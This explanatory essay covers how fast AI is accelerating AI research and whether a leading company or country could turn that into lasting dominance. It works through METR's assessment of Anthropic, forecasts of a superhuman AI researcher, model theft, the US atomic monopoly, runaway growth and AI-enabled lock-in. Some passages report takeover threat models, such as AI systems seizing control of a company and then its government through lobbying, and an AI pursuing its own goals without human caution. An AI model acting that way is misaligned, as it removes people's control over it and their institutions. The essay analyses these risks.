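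Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. If the redacted information could do that, Anthropic's speed-up may depend partly on methods that followers could copy, as in the leak row of the table.

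Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone would fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in speed. Adding the scores of recent internal models makes a sustained acceleration more likely. The size of the effect surprised some experts, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

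Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower than METR's. In August it said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

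Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, roughly estimates that researchers would need to be about ten times as productive. Software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers would need to be 4 to 9 times as productive, which is the square of the software speedup. The estimate rises to about ten times because ideas get harder to find.

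Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12 times. This is weaker support than it appears, because METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in May for its sample size and framing, and had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally.

METR studied only one company, so its results don't show how much of the speed-up adds to Anthropic's lead. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times what it was. If only the leader in the earlier example had that speed-up, after four months it would be ahead by what used to be 6.8 months of progress. But OpenAI and Google can use their own models for research, and followers can buy access to Claude. Leaders probably gain most from models they don't release.

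### When might AI take over the research?

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November mainly in response to METR's report, gives the AI Futures Project's new forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress in the group, had previously given a 50% chance that this would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress substantially.

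They used several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
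| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all extend recent trends and rely heavily on data about Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of the group's full model had put the chance of at least a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. The forecasters have not settled on why the model was wrong.

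Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the group's earlier AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

Several others have shortened their forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026).

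Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects this to take longer. In a debate described in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough to require a serious plan.

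Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree more about the consequences. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and that AI might automate AI research. But they expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

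METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it can't settle this dispute. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, a leader could have an intelligence explosion in its data centres and still need years to turn it into economic or military power. Followers could use that time to catch up.

### Stealing the lead

People who expect an intelligence explosion soon also tend to worry that someone will steal the AI behind it. Lifland and colleagues think that if a superhuman AI researcher arrives soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

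In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He worries that otherwise China could steal the system during an intelligence explosion, and that the laboratories would then find it too risky to slow down if their models became dangerous.

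This only partly reverses Christiano's earlier position. He had already agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but had been more doubtful that a company could.

A stolen model would close the software gap at once, but the follower would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. The lead would then depend much more on data centres than on who had automated research first.

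### The American atomic monopoly

A leader also has to act on its advantage. From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country that had built an atomic bomb, and it did not make that monopoly permanent.

Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested that the United States threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it would have had to accept inspections and give up its veto over punishments for violations while the United States still had its bombs.

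The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less power than it might seem. The country had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. A military review in 1949 concluded that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and would not seriously impair its army's ability to advance into Western Europe. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 even though it had no bomb of its own.

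American leaders also misjudged how long they had. In 1949 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given the American bomb design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Kokotajlo takes the episode as evidence that a lead can last despite spying, since the Soviet Union still needed four years.

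Moral and political limits also mattered. A preventive war would have killed millions of people in a country that had just been an ally, and the American public wanted its soldiers home. The case shows that a monopoly on a powerful weapon can fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. It only suggests that a government might decline to use such an advantage, because no one can know what the US government would have done with 1,000 bombs in 1946.

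AI could remove some of these limits. A country could use atomic bombs to destroy cities but not to govern them, while it might use advanced AI to disable an enemy's weapons, run factories and police a population. Domination might then require much less killing, which would make it more tempting. Bostrom also argued that the caution and uncertainty that hold back human governments might not hold back an AI pursuing its own goals.

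In other ways a leader in AI would be in a weaker position than the United States was in 1945. Its main rivals may already have nuclear weapons, and they might sabotage its data centres or attack if they expected to lose their ability to retaliate. It might also have only a few months to act, when four years was not long enough for the United States to build an overwhelming arsenal. For a few months to be enough, AI would have to speed up physical production as well as research.

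The leader may also be a company with no army. Kokotajlo answers that small groups often gain control of larger ones, so a company might take over its own government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. He usually imagines that AI systems have already taken control of the company by then, in which case the company's lead would not benefit its owners.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

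In 2025, Tom Davidson explored how one actor could peacefully become dominant by outgrowing everyone else. This route depends on growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, which could happen if AI and robots can build more AI and robots while also improving the technology.

Suppose an economy of size 1 grows at 10% a year, an economy of size 2 at 20%, and so on. The leader starts at 1.2 and the follower at 1. After five years, the leader is at 3 and the follower at 2. After eight years, the leader is at 30 and the follower at 5. The leader is now six times the follower's size, whereas its lead would have stayed at 20% if both had grown at the same constant rate.

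Yet the follower reaches every size just 20 months after the leader. No economy can keep growing like this, so at some point a lack of land, energy or materials will slow the leader down. The follower can then catch up within about 20 months, unless the leader has used that time to take something the follower needs. Resources in space, which Davidson also considers, might be one example of such preemption, because nobody uses most of them yet.

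The follower also has options that the example leaves out. It could copy the leader's technology, refuse to sell the leader minerals or chipmaking equipment, or join with other countries.

### Could AI keep a regime in power for good?

Every empire so far has eventually lost its power. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

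Human regimes change partly because rulers die, their successors want different things, and soldiers or officials refuse orders. A regime could replace these people with AI systems that had the goals it wanted to preserve. It could also store exact copies of the original systems and run them later to check whether newer ones had drifted from those goals. If it kept copies in many places, some would survive a local disaster.

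Error correction makes this kind of storage extremely reliable. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage in any year, and the institution compares all copies once a year and restores the version found in most of them. With three copies, the chance that a majority are damaged in the same year is about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%, and with nine a majority would be damaged in the same year about once in 80 million years.

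That calculation assumes that copies fail independently. If they all contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. The institution would also need AI systems that reliably have the goals their makers intended, because otherwise it could preserve goals that nobody chose. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to reliably give a superhuman AI researcher the intended goals.

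An institution could preserve a goal without knowing what that goal requires in a situation the people who set it never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could consult AI systems that understand the original intentions in great detail. This seems reasonable if the systems are trustworthy, but people who hold power might not agree on which goals to preserve, or might prefer to leave room to change their minds.

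Their argument doesn't require one company or country to win, because the strongest powers could set up such an institution together. But the institution must be able to defend itself against any outside rival from the start. The argument is therefore about how a dominant power could stay dominant, and a leader only four months ahead would still have to become dominant.
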